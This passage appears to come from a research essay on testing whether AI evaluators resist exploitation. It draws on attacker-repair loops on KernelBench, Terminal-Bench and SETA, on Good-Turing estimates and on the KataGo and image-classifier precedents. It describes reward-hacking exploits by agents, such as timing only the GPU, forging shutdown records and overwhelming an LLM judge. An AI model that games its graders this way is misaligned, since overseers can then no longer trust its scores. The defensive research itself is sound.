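A strong attacker's failure to find an exploit is still much better evidence that the evaluator is sound than an empty answer scoring zero, because the attacker was looking for one. The Bayesian formula for null tests also applies here, but the catch rate is now the share of exploitable evaluators that this attacker would have exploited. Nobody knows that share in advance, and in the few experiments that let us check, it depended heavily on which model attacked and what it could read.

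### Declared robust in the second round

In the repair loop that Zhong and colleagues ran on KernelBench, an evaluator counts as robust once all three attacks in a round fail, and the loop stops. They ran several versions of the loop and then tested the resulting evaluators for task 001 with stronger models. Each percentage is the share of 49 unhinted attempts that succeeded.

| Version of the loop | Declared robust in | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
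|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | – | 76% | 61% |
| Blind attacker, no shared repairs | round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| Blind attacker, shared repairs | round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Source-aware attacker, no shared repairs | round 8 | 0% | 0% |

The evaluator declared robust in round 2 was no harder for Opus 4.7 to exploit than the original. Known exploits still worked in 44% of Opus's attempts.

Bad luck may explain part of this. The loop's attacker was Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, succeeded in only 20% of attempts on that evaluator, and an attacker with that success rate fails three times running in 51% of cases. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of attempts, so three attempts by it would almost certainly have exposed the problem, with all three failing in only 6% of cases. More attempts by Gemini 3 Flash might also have exposed it.

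In the full version of the loop, with source access and shared repairs, every attack by the two stronger models failed from round eight on (after the correction that let honest programs pass again). Yet the loop's own attacker, a weaker model, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. The stronger models' attacks were a fixed collection written blind, so once an evaluator rejected them all, rescoring them couldn't reveal any remaining weakness.

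Opus's 49 attacks all failed, which by the rule of three puts its success rate in such attacks below about 6%. The 133 attacks based on published exploits also all failed, but Gemini built them from only 15 strategies, with about nine attempts at each. If attempts at the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, the sample is closer to 15 than to 133, and the upper limit on the success rate for a new strategy of the same kind is about 18%, compared with about 2% if all 133 attempts were independent.

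### What three attempts can show

If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of failing three times in a row. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that three attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 30% | 34% | 9 |
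| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

Turned around, three failures rule out only success rates above 63% at the usual 95% confidence.

A repair loop makes this worse because the attacker can miss an exploit by chance in every round. Suppose every repair leaves some exploit that the attacker finds in 30% of runs, and the loop stops, treating the evaluator as robust, when three independent runs in a round find nothing. The loop then has a 34% chance of wrongly stopping in each round, so it stops after about three rounds on average. The chance that it gets through ten rounds without stopping is 1.5%.

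In October, Zeng and colleagues also used three attempts per task for their final measurements. Before hardening, Claude Opus 5 had exploited 295 tasks across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA without hints. After hardening, its three attempts all failed on 201 of them. These failures don't establish that all 201 evaluators were repaired. The published percentages imply that, after hardening, Opus exploited two other tasks on which its three earlier attempts had failed. For each of these tasks, either the earlier attempts missed an exploit or the repairs created one.

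Still, three failures often mean more than the table suggests, because successes cluster. On the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus succeeded in 37 of 306 attempts, all on 18 of the 102 tasks. If success had been equally likely on every task, about 33 tasks would have had at least one. When Opus can find an exploit for a task, it seems to find one in most attempts. Three attempts are therefore reasonably good at detecting exploits this model finds easily, but nearly useless for an exploit it finds one time in fifty.

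On the KernelBench task of averaging a large grid, three attacks failed after the fifth repair, and the loop labeled the evaluator robust. Opus then beat the evaluator by doing the real computation on the CPU. The evaluator timed only the GPU, so it recorded almost no running time. Zeng and colleagues describe "robust" as the outcome of a stopping rule, not a guarantee.

More attempts are easy to run, but attempts by one model are never fully independent. Although summaries of earlier failures help the loop's attacker try new approaches, some ideas may not occur to that model even in a thousand attempts.

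### The same attacker with the code

What the attacker can read matters as much as how often it tries. The next table compares two kinds of attack by Opus 5 on the same hardened evaluators.

| Benchmark | Unhinted attempts that succeeded | Source-aware attempts that succeeded | Tasks exploited by source-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 12.1% | 63.1% | 71.6% |
| KernelBench | 0% | 81.1% | 88.7% |
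| SETA | 35.1% | 74.2% | 86.5% |

On KernelBench, a strong attacker found no exploits in 159 attempts, or in another 159 when it was given descriptions of known exploits. When the same model could see the code, it exploited nearly nine in ten tasks. A builder who had only the first two results would have had good reason to feel safe.

Hardening made source-aware attacks less successful. On Terminal-Bench, their success rate fell from 99.3% before any repair to 67.0% after ten rounds and 63.1% after 15, and it was still falling when the loop ended. But the exploit region was clearly still far from empty, and the failed blind attacks had given little sign of that.

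Something similar happens if the loop's own attacker can't read the code. Opus's success rate without hints on Terminal-Bench then fell to 26.8% of attempts after two rounds and was still 25.8% after 15. Such a weak attacker soon runs out of exploits, so the repairer has no new ones to fix.

The 63.1% overstates how often agents will cheat, because an agent under evaluation normally can't read the evaluator's code. It is still the better number for judging whether exploits exist. The code may not stay hidden, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and even without reading it, an optimizer can learn what it checks from the scores it receives.

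Giving an attacker descriptions of known exploits is a poor substitute for giving it the code. After Zeng and colleagues moved the grading to a separate sandbox, all three attacking models did worse with such descriptions than without them. The old exploits no longer worked, and the attackers presumably spent effort on them instead of on ones that did. A builder who tests a repaired evaluator only against a list of published exploits may therefore find less exploitation than an attacker without the list would.

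### The Good-Turing estimate

We can learn something about the exploits an attacker hasn't found from the pattern of those it has. Marcel Böhme, who studies software testing, borrowed a method for this from ecology in *STADS* (2018). Suppose an ecologist has caught 200 beetles and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the number of beetles caught.

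Suppose a builder runs 200 attacks on one version of an evaluator. Thirty succeed, using nine different exploits, four of which appear only once. The estimated chance that another attack finds a new exploit is 4/200, or one in fifty. This estimate comes from setting aside each attack in turn and counting how many used an exploit that appears in none of the other 199. Only the four attacks whose exploits appear once meet that condition.

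Böhme's example is a fuzzer, a program that generates odd inputs automatically, which he ran on a widely used image library. Here, a species is a path through the library's code. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about one in 142,000. After 24 hours, it had fallen to one in 1.3 million. A new crash must belong to an unseen species, so this chance is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

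When every attack fails, counting only exploits gives an estimate of zero, which is no help. A builder who also counts the different paths that failed attacks take through the evaluator's code can tell whether the search is still producing anything new.

A builder has to decide what counts as a new exploit before relying on the estimate. If any difference in the submitted program makes an exploit new, almost every successful exploit appears exactly once and the estimate hardly falls. If exploits are instead grouped into the eight broad classes of flaw, the estimate soon reaches zero. The count also has to start again after every repair, because the repair changes the evaluator.

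A common error, counting discoveries from the same run separately, makes the estimate too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which one unusual run reaches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. After 100 runs, 1,021 pieces have been reached by exactly one run, and dividing 1,021 by 100 gives an estimate of 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3/100. Similarly, a builder whose attackers use several new tricks in one attack should count the attack once.

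The more serious error makes the estimate too low. Böhme assumes that the search draws inputs in roughly the same way throughout, and his estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. As he puts it, "A net may not trap species smaller than its mesh." A long run can show that the same fuzzer will find little more that is new, but not what a different fuzzer would find.

Many fuzzers also change how they search, keeping inputs that reached new code and generating more like them, so some errors become more likely to turn up as the search goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that for such fuzzers the standard estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk, although *STADS* had expected this bias to shrink over a long run. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to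 run the search orders of magnitude longer to get the risk that low.

Reinforcement learning changes its search even more, because it trains the model to produce different answers. An exploit that occurs in one answer in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing in 200 attacks, yet training can turn it into the model's usual answer. The builder needs to know what an optimizer will produce after learning from a million answers, but the Good-Turing estimate covers only the next attack by the same attacker.

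### Image classifiers and the Go program KataGo

Other fields have already faced this problem. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel photographs it would otherwise label correctly. In a one-step attack, the attacker calculates which small change to each pixel most increases the classifier's error and makes all the changes at once. In an iterated attack, the attacker takes many smaller steps and recalculates after each.

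Classifiers trained on images altered by one-step attacks learned to resist those attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that this resistance held up even in large-scale tests. Iterated attacks were still more effective against these classifiers, mainly because of gradient masking. Training had distorted the error near the original image, so the calculation behind a one-step attack pointed in a useless direction. The harmful changes still existed, and an attacker who recalculated along the way could reach them.

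*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that some classifiers trained in this way scored much higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack used the correct label to calculate its changes to the image, and the classifier had apparently learned to read the label from them. The effect disappeared with iterated attacks, probably because their results are more varied. Anyone who tested only with the one-step attack would have seen excellent scores.

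Better search during training helped. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) cites earlier work in which classifiers trained on strong iterated attacks resisted both single-step and iterated attacks.

The Go program KataGo, which plays far better than any human, is a closer match because both sides kept learning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a program trained only to beat KataGo could win by getting it to form a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe. One author learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo corresponds to the evaluator, and the program trained against it corresponds to the optimizer.

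From December 2022, KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. They then continued training that attacker against the new KataGo, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% of the computing power used for the defense, and the winning strategy was only slightly different from the old one. An attacker trained from an earlier starting point found an unrelated weakness and won 91% of games.

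Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defense for nine rounds, much as a repair loop does. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker from outside those rounds, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games against it. The new attacker also used a ring, and it did worse when KataGo had more time per move.

In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did rather badly against KataGo, but the last attacker beat those versions as well. The researchers think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Their poor results could have been mistaken for progress by the defense.

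These precedents don't transfer to every evaluator. KataGo and the classifiers are neural networks, which learn a defense from examples and may learn it too narrowly. Whoever repairs a test suite can instead write a general rule, such as refusing every file the candidate was not asked to produce. The precedents therefore apply most closely to language models that serve as judges. A builder who retrains such a judge on known exploits should expect variations of them to keep working until someone shows otherwise.

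Tseng and colleagues also suggest a better way to report the result, since one of their definitions of robustness is the amount of computing power an attacker needs to win. Builders should have more confidence in an evaluator that resisted an attacker trained for a month than in one that resisted three attempts by a small model, even if neither has a known exploit.

### Attackers of the same generation

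Zhong and colleagues argue that undiscovered exploits matter less than these examples suggest. If the attacker in the audit and the agent that will later face the evaluator belong to the same generation of models, they learned from similar data and have similar abilities, so the agent will probably miss any exploit the attacker missed. The builder only needs an evaluator whose exploits current agents can't find, and can repeat the audit when better models arrive.

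Their results partly support the premise. When the blind loop with Gemini 3 Flash stopped in round 2, its repairs had helped a great deal against Gemini 3.1 Pro but not at all against Opus 4.7. On this one task, the two Gemini models used similar attacks, while Opus 4.7, from another company, used different ones. Model family seems to have mattered more than similar age, so an audit with one company's model is weaker evidence about agents built on another's.

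Reading the code may reduce this dependence. In October, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the source-aware attacker on Terminal-Bench, the finished loop cut the success rate of a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 43.5% to 7.8% when Sol was given no hints. Opus 5's success rate also fell by a little over 80%, so the repairs worked as well against another company's model as against one related to Luna.

The argument is weakest where Zhong and colleagues recommend it most, in reinforcement learning where the auditor is a copy of the model being trained. Both start with the same blind spots, but training rewards the agent for overcoming them. The agent that overwhelmed Gaia2's judge with code-like text learned to do so in small steps, and a copy of the untrained model might never have thought of it. Repeating the audit with the partly trained model would meet this objection, but it would interrupt the run.

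People can also attack a public benchmark, and they don't share a model's blind spots. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some exploits people devised require creative leaps that agents currently miss, and that their repairs worked far better against exploits that agents had found. This matters little for an evaluator used only in training, but a leaderboard with prizes or publicity at stake also has to withstand attacks by its entrants.

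### Isolation and proof

A search removes exploits one at a time and can't show that none remain. Some measures remove a whole class of exploits, including ones nobody has discovered. These measures don't depend on how clever the attacker is, but they do depend on other assumptions.

Isolation keeps the candidate away from something it could otherwise change. One SETA task asks the agent to repair a program that shuts down other programs in an orderly way. The first attack forged the records of an orderly shutdown. After the repairer had the evaluator watch the actual shutdown, three further attacks replaced the programs being shut down with more convenient ones, each in a different way. The repairer responded to the first two replacements by adding checks on how the programs behaved. After the third, it ran the candidate under an account without permission to alter the originals. Three new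 attacks by the loop's attacker then failed, as did all three source-aware attempts by Opus 5, which had succeeded every time before. Three attempts are few, but there is also a reason to expect them to fail, because the permission rule blocks every exploit that needs to alter the originals, whatever method it uses.

Isolation relies on a correctly placed boundary, enforcement software without holes, and a proper check of whatever crosses the boundary. On Terminal-Bench, the separate sandbox stopped most of the published exploits, but the success rate of Opus's source-aware attempts fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%. An attacker that can read the code can put the exploit into the output, which has to cross the boundary. The rate was 92.8% with the loop of attacks and repairs alone, and 63.1% with the loop and the sandbox together. In the grid-averaging task, the candidate could not tamper with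 the isolated timer, but it didn't need to, because the timer did not measure the processor that was doing the work.

Unlike a failed attack, a proof can show that no exploit exists. Suppose the builder of the toy sorting grader adds the missing check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Only one list of those numbers is in ascending order, so the grader now accepts only the right answer, and the exploit region is empty.

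Even this proof has conditions. The builder must really want an ascending list, and the code must carry out the checks as written. The candidate must also be isolated from the grader, so that it can do nothing except submit a list. A program running on the same machine could alter the grader, and the proof would then be about code that is no longer running.

Other proofs cover only a limited set of attacks. For image classifiers, *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* mentions certified defenses against norm-bounded attacks, which change the image by no more than a fixed amount. These certificates don't cover larger changes or different kinds of change, such as rotating the image.

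For most evaluators, nobody has a proof that no exploit exists, and no general method will produce one. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that no method can determine in general even exactly how much code a fuzzer can reach. A method that could do this efficiently would also solve the problem of verifying software. A proof is even harder to get for a language model that grades essays, because it would need an exact definition of a good essay, and builders use such a judge because they can't write that definition.
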